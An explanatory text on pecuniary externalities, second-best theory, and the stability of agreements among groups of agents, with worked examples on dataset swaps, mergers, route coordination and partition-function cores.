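A group can also affect outsiders by changing prices. If several agents buy more computing time for their firms, the market price might rise from 10 to 10.1 per hour. An outsider who buys five hours then pays 0.5 more, which goes to the sellers. The outsider is worse off, but total surplus has not changed. Economists call this price effect a pecuniary externality, to distinguish it from direct effects such as pollution or a slower computer.

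Buyers and sellers will also adjust how much they trade. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why these adjustments do no damage when the price change is small. A buyer who has chosen well values the last hour at almost exactly its price, and so loses almost nothing by buying slightly less. The argument requires that everyone take prices as given, that supply equal demand, and that all profits go to people inside the economy. It therefore doesn't cover buyers who agree to buy less to push the price down.

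The argument also breaks down when important markets are missing. Most people cannot insure their earning power, for example, and most firms cannot insure their profits. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) give a numerical example of this failure in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. One kind of producer makes good X, another kind makes good Y, and everyone consumes both. There are two equally likely states of the world. A given effort yields twice as much X in state 1 as in state 2, and the reverse is true of Y. Each producer must divide its effort between the two states before knowing which will occur. Once the state has occurred, the producers trade in a competitive market, but nobody can buy insurance beforehand.

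| | Output in producer's good state | Output in producer's bad state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each producer chooses alone | 1.1150 | 0.4425 | 1.2091 |
| All producers take more risk | 1.2035 | 0.3983 | 1.2106 |

Producers who choose individually take too little risk. In state 1, the X producers are well off and the Y producers are poor. If all the X producers made more X for that state, X would be cheaper just when the Y producers were short of income. The Y producers could do the same for the X producers in state 2. These price changes would partially insure everyone. But no single producer is large enough to move a price, so none has a reason to consider this effect.

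Lee and Zeckhauser give a second example with different productivities, in which everyone would gain from taking less risk. It is therefore hard to predict whether the mistake will be too much risk or too little. They also note that this kind of inefficiency does not arise if everyone faces the same opportunities, as when a recession hits all firms alike.

Greenwald and Stiglitz show that the problem is general. In economies with missing markets or imperfect information, which in practice means all economies, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. In one of their examples, an insurer cannot observe how careful each customer is, so it bases its premium on the average. A customer who takes more care lowers the premium for everyone but gets almost none of the benefit. A subsidy for fire extinguishers or a tax on alcohol could therefore help all the customers, even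 if each insurer and customer have already agreed on the best contract available to the two of them, given what the insurer can observe.

A similar effect occurs in markets where buyers know only the average quality of what is for sale. Each seller's decision to enter or leave changes what every buyer can expect. A marketplace where AI agents hire one another could have this problem if the agents hiring could not tell good agents from bad ones.

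These results are better evidence that improvements exist than that they are large. In Lee and Zeckhauser's first example, the gain is only about 0.1% of expected utility. Greenwald and Stiglitz set aside whether a political process would choose the right tax.

### Whether the groups can pay each other

Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on whether payments are possible, as in the earlier example of the two servers. Suppose that each unit of A's activity still reduces B's payoff by 8, but that B's activity no longer affects A. Both groups choose level 6. A gets 36, the most it can get from its own activity, and B gets 36 − 48 = −12.

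If the groups cannot pay each other, this outcome is globally efficient, however large B's loss is. Any change in A's level would hurt A, and any change in B's level would hurt B without helping A.

If the two groups can pay each other, the outcome is no longer efficient. Cutting A's level to 2 would reduce A's payoff from 36 to 20, a loss of 16, and raise B's from −12 to 20, a gain of 32. Any payment from B to A between 16 and 32 would leave both groups better off. With a payment of 24, each would gain 8. Scheid and colleagues find a similar result for their two firms. The downstream firm offers to cover the profit that the upstream firm gives up by producing less, and the upstream firm then produces the efficient amount. Groups may not reach such a bargain in practice.

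Groups that harm each other equally have less need for payments, because they can trade restraint for restraint. In the first example, with *c* = 8 in both directions, each group gained 16 without payments when both cut back to 2. Such a trade is less useful when the harm is unequal. If each unit of B's activity harmed A by only 0.1, B would have little to offer. B could persuade A to cut back slightly by cutting back a little itself, but B would gain at most about 1.6. With payments, the two groups could gain about 16 between them.

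Two observers who agree on every payoff could therefore disagree about whether A's level of 6 is efficient, because only one assumes that B can pay. Whether an AI agent can pay may depend on what its owner authorizes. For example, a purchasing agent that can spend money only on supplies could not pay another firm's agent to use less of a shared system, however much its owner would gain.

### Fixing one problem while others remain

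So far, each group has been locally efficient. Now suppose that, in the case where both groups harm each other at *c* = 8, B's two agents don't trust each other and agree only on level 2. They could gain by moving to level 6, so B is not even locally efficient. If they resolve their disagreement and move to 6, B gains 16 but A loses 32, so total surplus falls from −8 to −24.

B's improvement lowers total surplus because B's internal problem was limiting an activity that B would otherwise overdo. When B moves from level *b* to 6, it gains (6 − *b*)² and harms A by *c*(6 − *b*), so total surplus rises only if 6 − *b* is greater than *c*. Starting from level 2, the move would raise total surplus if *c* were below 4. With *c* = 8, moving to 6 lowers total surplus from any starting level below 6.

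The University of Basel's *Second-Best Worlds* considers a polluting monopolist, which has the same two problems. A monopolist keeps its price high by producing too little, which also limits its pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would lower prices but could do more harm than good if the new competitors polluted freely.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the general result in 1956, in *The General Theory of Second Best*. Efficiency for a whole economy requires many conditions to hold at once. If one cannot hold, the best available outcome generally requires departing from the others too. Removing one inefficiency is therefore not guaranteed to help if others remain.

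The additive formula used so far can't show this, because the surplus-maximizing level for B is 2 whatever A does. Suppose instead that each group's load slows the other's jobs, so that A's payoff is 12*a* − *a*² − 0.5*ab* and B's is 12*b* − *b*² − 0.5*ab*. Total surplus is highest when both run at level 4. Now suppose that A's level is fixed at 6.

| A's level | B's level | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
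| 4 | 4 | 48 |
| 6 | 4 | 44 |
| 6 | 3 | 45 |

With A at 6, B should run at 3. Moving B to 4, its level in the ideal outcome, would make the total worse.

Lipsey and Lancaster illustrated the theorem with tariffs, as Lipsey (2007) recalls in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*. A small country produces good X and imports Y and Z at fixed world prices. If the tariff on Z has to stay, the best tariff on Y is not generally zero. When Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best tariff on Y lies between zero and the tariff on Z, because free trade in Y would draw buyers away from Z, which they already buy too little of. When people use Y together with Z, the government should subsidize Y. When they use Y together with X, it should set a higher tariff on Y than on Z.

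The theorem has an exception for parts of an economy that do not affect one another's choices. In the additive version of the shared system, moving B to 2 raises total surplus by the same amount wherever A is. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out this kind of exception in 1965. Lipsey accepts it but says he knows of few, if any, cases where anyone has shown it empirically.

The theorem also doesn't cast doubt on Pareto improvements themselves. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds it plausible that the best achievable state is still the one closest to the ideal, provided we measure closeness in things that are valuable in themselves and always better to have more of. Agents' payoffs are a natural candidate, so a Pareto improvement is safe no matter what else is wrong, as long as it is an improvement for the whole group and not just for a subgroup.

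Economists disagree about how much the theorem should affect practice. Yew-Kwang Ng argues that when neither the ideal nor the second-best outcome is achievable, it is often best to follow the rules for the ideal one wherever possible. Lipsey (2012) rejects this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, maintaining that the effect of any single change depends on its context. In the last example, Ng's advice would work if A were equally likely to be stuck at 6 or at 2 and B had to choose without knowing which. B's best choice would then be 4, as in the ideal outcome. But locally efficient groups that slow each other down do not err equally in both directions. In this version of the system, both would settle on 4.8, which is too high.

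## Can cooperation inside subgroups leave everyone worse off than no cooperation?

Cooperation inside subgroups can leave everyone worse off than no cooperation. In the two-group computing system with *c* = 8, both groups would get 0 if their members could not agree on anything, but both get −12 when each group's members cooperate. The same can happen when rivals trade data or when drivers coordinate their routes. More strangely, when firms merge, the firms that cooperate can lose while the outsider gains.

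### Rivals who swap copies

Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, study agents that swap copies of digital goods such as datasets. Both partners keep their originals, so each ends up with one more good than before. Pharmaceutical companies might share drug-discovery data in this way, and technology firms cross-license patents. A new dataset helps the agent that receives it but hurts that agent's competitors. If agent *i* holds *xᵢ* goods, its payoff is

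*uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − (the sum of *βᵢⱼ* × *xⱼ* over all other agents *j*).

The number *βᵢⱼ*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly *i* and *j* compete. The agents cannot pay one another, and they may not pass on copies they received from someone else.

When two agents swap, each gains 1 from its new good and loses *β* because its partner also has a new one. The net gain, 1 − *β*, is always positive, so two agents that each own something the other lacks will want to swap, whatever everyone else does. Each agent outside the swap loses 2*β*, because two of its competitors each have a new good.

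Suppose that A, B and C each own one dataset that the others lack, and that *β* is 0.6 for every pair.

| Stage | Datasets held by A, B, C | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A and B swap | 2, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| A and C swap | 3, 2, 2 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| B and C swap | 3, 3, 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Every swap gives both partners 0.4 and costs the third agent 1.2. Each agent takes part in two swaps and sits out one, so it loses 0.4 overall. C could not protect itself by refusing to trade, because it would stay at −1.4 after A and B had swapped. All three would do better if nobody traded, but any two of them would gain by breaking an agreement not to trade.

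Yang and Kandasamy call an allocation stable if no two agents can both gain from another swap. In their example with three agents and *β* = 0.9, the only stable allocation that swaps can reach is the one in which everyone holds everything. Each agent's payoff falls from −0.8 at the starting point to −2.4 in that allocation, so all three would prefer not to have swapped.

They prove a more general result for groups in which each agent's *β* values add up to at least 1. If no agent owns every good at the start, handing out more copies can never be a Pareto improvement. The agent that receives the fewest new goods gets some number *q* of them, which are worth *q* to it. Its rivals each receive at least *q* new goods, which together lower the agent's utility by at least *q*, so the agent cannot gain overall. If any rival receives more than *q*, the agent is strictly worse off.

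In a large group, even mild rivalry meets this condition. If *β* is the same for every pair, the threshold is 0.5 with three agents but only 0.1 with eleven. A swap that helps a pair slightly can also hurt the other agents much more. Yang and Kandasamy describe a case with four agents, one dataset each and *β* = 0.9, where every agent starts at −1.7. If two agents swap, they gain only 0.1 each, while the other two drop to −3.5. If the other two then swap, they also gain 0.1 each, and all four end up at −3.4.

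When each agent's *β* values add up to less than 1, everyone gains if each agent receives one more good. But pairwise swaps can stop too early. In an example with three agents and nine goods, a poor choice of swaps leaves every agent without one of the goods, and no two agents can make another trade. Yang and Kandasamy design an exchange protocol with more careful rules for choosing swaps. Goldman and Starr's example with three traders shows that stability and efficiency need not coincide when agents trade in pairs, so Yang and Kandasamy's remark that the two coincide in exchange without competition is too strong for that case.

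Between these cases, the result can depend on which datasets each agent starts with. Suppose one agent competes with four others at *β* = 0.26, and those four compete with one another at only *β* = 0.01. There are three datasets. Each of the four starts with two, and everyone ends up with all three. If the first agent starts with one dataset, it gains 0.96 and the others gain 0.45 each. If it starts with two, it loses 0.04 and the others gain 0.71 each.

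The model assumes, for simplicity, that all goods are equally valuable and that a rival's tenth dataset harms an agent as much as the rival's first. It also includes only the competitors' payoffs. Patients might gain from faster drug development even if every company that shared data ended up worse off, so an outcome that is inefficient for the companies could be efficient once patients' gains are included.

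### Mergers that lose money

A merger lets several firms choose their output together. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, found that when firms compete in quantities, a merger often leaves the merging firms worse off, even though the merged firm could always produce what its parts produced before. They published the work in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*.

Suppose three identical firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If each firm chooses the quantity that maximizes its own profit, given the quantities of the others, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/16. Now suppose two of them merge.

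| Stage | Output of the merging firms | Output of the outsider | Price | Joint profit of the merging firms | Profit of the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/16 = 0.125 | 1/16 = 0.063 |
| After the merger, outsider unchanged | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 = 0.141 | 3/32 = 0.094 |
| After the outsider responds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/9 = 0.111 |

The merged firm cuts output because a higher price now benefits both of its parts. This would be profitable if the outsider kept producing 1/4, as the test of local efficiency assumes. But the higher price makes it worthwhile for the outsider to expand, which pushes the price back down, and the merging firms end up with a combined profit of 1/9 instead of 2/16.

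Going back to the old output of 1/2 would work only if the merged firm could commit to it, because with the outsider producing 1/4, the merged firm would again want to cut back to 3/8. If it could commit to a quantity before the outsider chose, its best choice would be 1/2, and it would earn exactly what its two parts earned before the merger.

Salant and colleagues point out that a merger always raises the industry's total profit, so when the merging firms lose money, the outsiders gain more than those firms lose. Buyers are worse off in this example, however, because the price rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If the whole group includes buyers, its total surplus falls from about 0.47 to 0.44.

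With a straight-line demand curve and constant, equal unit costs, a merger lowers its members' joint profit if it includes fewer than 80% of the firms. Exactly 80% is enough only in an industry of five, where four merging firms break even. At least ten firms must merge in an industry of 12, and at least 92 in an industry of 100. With 12 firms, the merging firms' joint loss grows until seven have merged and shrinks after that. A merger of all the firms is always profitable because no outsider is left to expand.

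The exact threshold depends on these assumptions. Real mergers may save costs, and if costs rise with output, outsiders will expand less. Salant and colleagues also consider that executives may foresee such losses and avoid the mergers that would cause them. The calculation also applies to agreements to restrict output without a legal merger, such as a price-fixing deal between AI agents, as long as outsiders compete in the same way.

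### Drivers who coordinate their routes

Drivers who pick their fastest route ignore the delay they cause others. A group that plans its routes together, such as a delivery fleet, accounts for the delays its members cause one another but not those it causes outsiders. Researchers measure the overall effect with the price of collusion, which is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium after groups have formed, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium when everyone drives independently. A value above 1 means coordination has made travel slower overall. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced the measure in 2006, according to *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015). They showed that it can be arbitrarily high in some games but never exceeds 1 on simple road networks.

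Cooperation inside a subgroup can be harmless, as in an example where two roads lead from the same origin to the same destination. The wide road takes 60 minutes however many people use it, and the narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fraction of all drivers on it. Independent drivers all end up on the narrow road and take 60 minutes. If half the drivers form a group, it minimizes its average time by sending half its members down the wide road. The narrow road then takes 45 minutes, so the group averages 52.5 minutes and the outsiders take 45. Both are better off, and the price of collusion is about 0.81.

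Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proves that this pattern holds generally for parallel roads between one origin and one destination, assuming that every road gets slower as traffic increases, at a constant or growing rate. When drivers form groups, average travel time falls for every group and for the independent drivers. Smaller groups do better than larger ones, and the independent drivers do best because they free ride, getting emptier roads without taking detours.

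Coordination can hurt when groups start from different places. Suppose groups A and B have 70 drivers each. Each group has a private road, where the trip takes one minute for each car on the road. Both groups can also use a shared road, where the trip takes half a minute for each car.

| Who coordinates | Average time of A | Average time of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
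| Only A | 33.7 minutes | 37.1 minutes |
| Both groups | 35.7 minutes | 35.7 minutes |

Without coordination, 35 drivers from each group take their private road and 35 take the shared road, which is also the best possible split for all 140 drivers. A driver on A's private road delays only members of A, but one on the shared road also delays members of B, so when A coordinates, it moves drivers onto the shared road. B does the same, and each group ends up with 30 drivers on its private road and 40 on the shared road. Each group gains by coordinating whatever the other does, but both are slower when both coordinate. The damage is small in this example, with a price of collusion of only about 1.02.

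Other work identifies more networks in which coordination is safe. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang extend the result for side-by-side roads to any network that can be built by repeatedly joining smaller ones end to end or side by side (*The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*). They also report that Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses had proved coordination safe for groups of equal size with the same origin and destination (*The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, 2009). Huang studies what happens when fleets combine instead of individual drivers (*Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*).

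| Who combines | Network | Delay on each road | Can total travel time rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual drivers | Roads joined end to end or side by side, one origin and destination | Grows at a constant or increasing rate | No |
| Individual drivers | Several origins and destinations | Even if it grows at a constant rate | Yes |
| Fleets | "Well-designed", one origin and destination | Grows at a constant rate | No |
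| Fleets | Two routes with a link between them, one origin and destination | Grows at a constant rate | Yes |
| Fleets | Three side-by-side roads | Grows at an increasing rate | Yes |

Huang calls a network well-designed if the best routing never takes traffic off any road as total traffic grows. On three parallel roads, total travel time never rises when individual drivers form groups, but it can rise when fleets merge. The two cases have different starting points because separate fleets already avoid some of the congestion that independent drivers cause. Huang left open whether groups of individual drivers can ever raise total travel time in a network with one origin and one destination.

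All the safe cases assume that extra traffic never makes a road faster, but adaptive traffic lights can make this false. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) describes a simulation of ten autonomous vehicles and five human drivers choosing between two routes. At first all 15 took the shorter route, which minimized total travel time, and none could gain by switching alone. But if at least two vehicles took the longer route, the lights increased its green time from 19 to 31 seconds per cycle and cut the shorter route's from 21 to 9.

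Three autonomous vehicles that switched routes together saved between 2 and 7 seconds each. But average travel time for all vehicles rose by about 30%, and one autonomous vehicle outside the group went from 27 seconds to 77. That vehicle and one human driver then did better by switching too. After this, no vehicle could gain by changing route alone. The first three to switch were still slightly faster than at the start, but the average for all autonomous vehicles had risen from 48 seconds to 60.

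Psarou and colleagues found profitable groups under 244 combinations of traffic and signal settings, and proved that none can exist in their network if the signals are fixed. They assume that the vehicle organizing the group knows everyone's travel time under every combination of routes, which would be hard to know in a real city. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024) likewise finds that a selfish autonomous fleet may save time at the expense of human drivers when its share of traffic is small.

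### What separates harmful from harmless cases

If a group's activity helps outsiders and nobody changes their behavior in response, cooperation inside groups is better than no cooperation. In the computing system with *c* = −8, each group gets 84 instead of 0. If the activity hurts outsiders, cooperation inside groups is better only when the harm is small enough. When two groups both cooperate internally, each gets 36 − 6*c*, which is better than no cooperation as long as *c* is below 6. With *n* groups, the limit is 6/(*n* − 1), which is 3 for three groups and 0.6 for eleven. Dataset swaps have a similar limit, at which the partners' combined gain equals the other agents' combined loss.

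These limits apply when outsiders don't react. In the merger, the outsider gained from the merged firm's restraint, and the merged firm lost only because the outsider expanded. A reaction can also work in a group's favor. In the version of the computing system where each group's load slows the other's jobs, A's payoff is 12*a* − *a*² − 0.5*ab*. Suppose B is running alone at level 6 when A's members reach an agreement. If B stayed at 6, A would choose 4.5 and get 20.25. But B's jobs now run more slowly, so B cuts back. Both groups settle at 4.8, and A gets 23.04.

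In both examples, outsiders do more when the group does less, and vice versa. When outsiders react this way, an agreement to cut back on something that hurts the others is worth less to its members than it first appears, and an agreement to do more of it is worth more.

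## Would some subgroup gain by leaving an agreement that is efficient for all?

When agreements within subgroups leave everyone worse off, the obvious remedy is a full agreement, meaning one binding agreement that includes every agent. A full agreement can maximize total surplus and divide it through payments. But no agent has to sign, and some may do better outside. Game theorists therefore ask whether the agreement's outcome is in the core, the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on for its members by leaving and acting on its own.

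Without externalities, a subgroup that leaves can earn a fixed amount whatever the others do, so checking whether it would gain takes only arithmetic. Suppose three agents can earn 12 together, any two can earn 7, and one alone can earn 2. If they split the 12 equally, each agent gets 4 and any two get 8, so no subgroup gains by leaving and the split is in the core. If any two could earn 9, the core would be empty. Each of the three pairs would need at least 9, or 27 in all. Since that total counts each agent twice, the three agents would need at least 13.5, which is more than the 12 they can earn together.

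With externalities, the amount is no longer fixed. What a subgroup earns after leaving depends on what the remaining agents do, and that depends on whether they stay together, split up or form new groups. (With only two agents the problem doesn't arise, since the one left behind has nobody to regroup with.)

### A value for every division into groups

*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) uses a partition function, which gives each subgroup a separate value for every way of dividing the agents into groups. The older characteristic function, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced, gives each subgroup only one value.

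Ray and Vohra explain how to derive a partition function from a game in which agents choose actions. For each way of dividing the agents into groups, they take the outcome in which all the groups are locally efficient simultaneously, and use the payoffs from that outcome as the values for that division. A partition function therefore already contains a prediction about how groups will act, but not about which groups will form.

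Suppose four groups share the computing system, with *c* = 2. Each group acts as a single agent, so a subgroup is any one, two or three of the four groups. If *k* groups sign an agreement, each counts the harm that its activity does to the other *k* − 1. The condition for the best level becomes 12 − 2*a* − 2(*k* − 1) = 0, so *a* = 7 − *k*. A group on its own still runs at 6.

| Division | Levels | Payoff of each group in an agreement | Payoff of each outsider | Total surplus |
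|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6, 6, 6, 6 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Two agree | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Two separate pairs agree | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | – | 20 |
| Three agree | 4, 4, 4, 6 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| All four agree | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | – | 36 |

When three agree, for example, each earns 32 from its own activity and loses 2 × (4 + 4 + 6) = 28 to the others' activity. The outsider earns 36 and loses 2 × 12 = 24.

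Every merger in this table raises the joint payoff of the groups that merge. It also helps any outsiders, because the merged groups cut back on the harmful activity. Economists say that such a game has positive externalities, meaning that agreements to limit the activity benefit outsiders, even though the activity itself is harmful. Outsiders gain more than members do because they free ride on the members' restraint, so a group might want to leave the full agreement.

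### What a group can expect if it leaves

Suppose all four groups have signed, each gets 9, and group A is considering leaving. Economists have defined several versions of the core, each based on a different assumption about how B, C and D would respond.

Under the gamma assumption, if A leaves, the remaining groups dissolve their agreement and each acts alone. Every group then returns to level 6 and A gets 0, so A is better off staying. Two groups that left together would get 2 between them instead of 18, and three would get 12 instead of 27. The equal split is therefore in the gamma core. So are some very unequal splits, such as 24 for one group and 4 for each of the others, because even three groups leaving together would get only 4 each.

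Under the delta assumption, if A leaves, the remaining groups stay together and choose the levels that are best for the three of them. A then gets 12, which is more than the 9 it gets by staying. No division of the surplus would keep every group in the agreement, because each would need at least 12. That adds up to 48, and the full agreement produces only 36, so the delta core is empty. If B, C and D instead kept running at 3, A would get 18.

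With this payoff formula and at least four groups, a single group always gains by leaving if the others stay together, whatever the value of *c*, as long as the efficient level is above zero. With four groups and *c* = 1, each gets 20.25 in the full agreement, and a group that left would get 21. The gain from leaving grows with the number of groups. With ten groups and the same *c*, each gets 2.25 in the full agreement, and a group that left would get 18.

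The alpha assumption is the most pessimistic. Under it, a subgroup's value is only what it can guarantee itself when the outsiders do it as much harm as they can. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reasoned this way about zero-sum games, in which hurting an opponent is the same as helping oneself. In the shared system, the outsiders could do unlimited damage without a cap on their activity, so suppose each agent's activity is capped at 12. If B, C and D all ran at 12, A would get 36 − 72 = −36.

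| Who leaves | Joint payoff in the full agreement | If the rest dissolve (gamma) | If the rest stay together (delta) | If the rest do their worst (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 9 | 0 | 12 | −36 |
| Two groups | 18 | 2 | 10 | −46 |
| Three groups | 27 | 12 | 12 | −24 |

The alpha assumption is hard to believe because it requires outsiders to hurt themselves. A group that runs at level 12 earns nothing from its own activity, when it could earn 36 at level 6. Ray and Vohra similarly object that firms forming a cartel have little reason to fear that their rivals will flood the market until nobody makes a profit.

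The alpha core also includes splits that some groups would not accept, such as 60 for A and −8 each for B, C and D. Those three could get 0 each with no agreement, but under the alpha assumption they stay because A might run at 12 if they left.

### Which response is credible?

Once A has left, B, C and D get 4 each if they stay together and 0 each if they split up. If they consider only these payoffs, they will stay together. A can foresee this and will leave, so the full agreement fails.

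Ray and Vohra argue that a theory should derive the outsiders' response from the outsiders' own interests instead of assuming one. Their concept of an equilibrium binding agreement starts with the smallest agreements and works up, and it allows agreements only to split. If every group is alone, nothing can split further. A pair holds together because a member that left would fall from 1 to 0. An agreement of three also holds, because a member would get 4 whether it left or stayed. A group that leaves the agreement of four can therefore expect the other three to stay together, and it will get 12.

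The tie in this example is not essential. de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, discuss a game in which three agents can produce 24 together and nothing apart. If only two cooperate, they produce 12, 13 or 14, depending on which two they are, and the third gets 9 by free riding. A standard rule for dividing the 24 gives the agents 7.5, 8 and 8.5, so each would rather be the free rider. The two left behind would keep cooperating, because they would still get 6 to 7 each instead of nothing. Total surplus would fall only from 24 to between 21 and 23, whereas in the shared system it falls from 36 to 24.

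In other cases, the groups left behind would split up. In the earlier market with three identical firms, where a merger of two lost money, a cartel of all three would earn 1/4 in total, or about 0.083 each. A firm that left would earn 0.111 if the other two stayed together, but only 0.063 if they separated. The other two would separate, because they would earn 0.125 between them apart and only 0.111 together. The firm that left would then earn less than it did in the cartel, so the cartel holds. However, the cartel is efficient only for the firms, and not once buyers are included.

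Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz gave a different reason for the gamma assumption in 1983 (recounted in Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme's 2025 paper, *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*). If a group exists by the agreement of all its members, it ceases to exist when one of them withdraws. This reasonably describes some contracts, but it doesn't explain why B, C and D would not sign a new contract without A.

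One explanation, from Chander's *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (2015), is that groups that look far enough ahead may dissolve a partial agreement because doing so leads back to the full one. After A leaves, B could leave the agreement of three without lowering its payoff. C could then leave D, giving up a payoff of 1. All four groups would then be at 0 and would gain by signing the full agreement again. B and C would end up with 9, more than they had when they moved, and A would have gained nothing by leaving. Chander proves that an equal split is stable in this sense whenever the agents are interchangeable, members of larger groups get less each than members of smaller ones, and the full agreement has the highest total surplus. The four-group example meets all three conditions.

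Chander also describes a repeated game in which the agents announce whom they want to join. If they all end up alone, they try again in the next round. B, C and D could then either get 4 each in every round, or get 0 for one round and 9 each from then on. If they are patient, they will choose the second.

This makes the threat to dissolve much more believable, but only if A is willing to come back. If A could bind itself never to sign, B, C and D would do best to accept 4 each, and A would keep its 12. The argument also depends on B, C and D trusting one another. If C and D preferred to stay as a pair, they would get 1 each, B would get 4, and the talks might never resume.

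The order of the assumptions is reversed when mergers hurt outsiders, as when two rivals pool their data and compete harder against a third. An agent that leaves then does worse if the others stay together than if they separate. Chander shows that the delta core is contained in the gamma core when mergers help outsiders, and contains it when mergers hurt them.

### When nobody knows how the others will regroup

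A subgroup that considers leaving may not know how the others will respond. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let each subgroup assign a probability to every way the outsiders might regroup. The subgroup then compares its share of the full agreement with its average payoff from leaving, weighted by those probabilities. The gamma and delta assumptions are the special cases in which the subgroup is certain that the others will all separate (gamma) or all stay together (delta).

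In the four-group example, suppose A believes that B, C and D will stay together with probability *p* and otherwise dissolve completely. A then expects 12*p* from leaving, so it will leave if *p* is above 3/4. If A believes instead that two of the three would still cooperate if the three-way agreement failed, it expects 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 5/8. Two or three groups would not leave together whatever they believed, because they could get at most 10 or 12.

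Lekeas and Stamatopoulos look for beliefs that keep the core nonempty when the players are interchangeable. For games in which mergers help outsiders, they impose two main requirements. First, in a three-player game, a player who considers leaving must think it sufficiently unlikely that the other two will stay together. Second, as the number of players grows from *n* to *n* + 1, the amount a subgroup expects from leaving must fall to at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of what it was. From three players to four, it must fall by at least a quarter. They justify this by arguing that outsiders will find it harder to coordinate when there are more of them.

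The theorem holds even if the agents' beliefs are wrong. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos present these beliefs partly as a rule of thumb for agents who cannot work out what the others will do. That is realistic when there are many agents, since even ten outsiders can divide themselves into groups in 115,975 ways. But an agreement that depends on mistaken beliefs is fragile. If A wrongly thinks that B, C and D would probably split up if it left, it will stay only until it learns otherwise. The theorem therefore shows when agents will think it unwise to leave, but not whether they are right.

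### Pollution and garbage

The gamma assumption became prominent through work on pollution that crosses borders. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, which first appeared in 1997, ask whether all the affected countries could sign an efficient agreement that no subgroup would want to leave. They assume that if a subgroup left, the remaining countries would each pursue their own interests separately. They consider it implausible that the remaining countries would pollute as much as possible to punish those that left, or that they would keep their emissions unchanged.

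Under this assumption, Chander and Tulkens prove that the core is not empty by constructing an agreement that belongs to it. The agreement specifies how much each country must reduce its pollution and includes payments between countries. Without these payments, a country with high costs of reduction and little to gain from cleaner air would be better off outside.

The result shows that an efficient treaty can be stable even if no authority can force countries to join. Whether it applies to an actual treaty depends on what the other countries would do if one left. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but the protocol came into force without it in 2005. That is closer to the delta assumption, under which an agreement that includes everyone is much harder to sustain.

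Some efficient agreements fail because a subgroup would gain by leaving even if it expected the worst possible response from the outsiders. In *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969), each player has a bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard. If a subgroup forms, its members dump all their garbage on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump all of theirs on the subgroup.

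Suppose three players each have one bag, and each bag lowers the payoff of whoever receives it by 1. If all three agree, the three bags still end up among them, for a joint payoff of −3. Any two of them could instead dump their bags on the third and receive only the third player's bag, for a joint payoff of −1. To prevent this, the full agreement would have to give each pair at least −1. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the three players would need a total of at least −1.5, but their total is only −3. The core is therefore empty, and the same argument works for any larger number of players.

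Instability does not reduce total surplus in this game, because dumping only moves the same three bags between yards. Every outcome is therefore efficient, including the full agreement. But some pair always has a reason to break any agreement about who gets the garbage.

*Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* (Abe, 2020) studies a version in which players can divide their garbage among several yards but cannot pay one another. The gamma and delta cores are still empty, but the alpha core is not. Suppose A starts with 3 units of garbage, B with 12 and C with 15. If each player keeps its own, B and C can both gain by dumping all their garbage on A, who can send back at most 3 units.

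The outcome in which B and C do this is in the alpha core. A receives 27 units and cannot find an ally. If A proposed an alliance to B, for example, B would have to consider that C might respond by dumping all 15 of its units on B, who currently receives at most 3. Abe calls this arrangement bullying and points out that a stable outcome need not be desirable.

### Is the agreement of the whole always the most efficient division?

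So far, the full agreement has always had at least as much total surplus as any other division of the agents into groups. This must be true if every merger benefits those who merge and never hurts outsiders, because the agents can then keep merging until only one group is left, and total surplus cannot fall at any step. If mergers can hurt outsiders, benefits to those who merge may not be enough.

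*Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir, 2007) shows that agreements that are efficient within subgroups do not always stay efficient for the whole group. This happens when mergers hurt outsiders, as in this example with three agents.

| Division | Value of each group | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| All three apart | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| Two together, one apart | 9, 1 | 10 |
| All three together | 11 | 11 |

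Two agents that merge raise their joint payoff from 8 to 9, but the outsider loses 3, so the total payoff of all three falls from 12 to 10. If the outsider then joins them, the total rises to 11. Each merger benefits the agents who take part in it, but the total ends up lower than it was before either merger.

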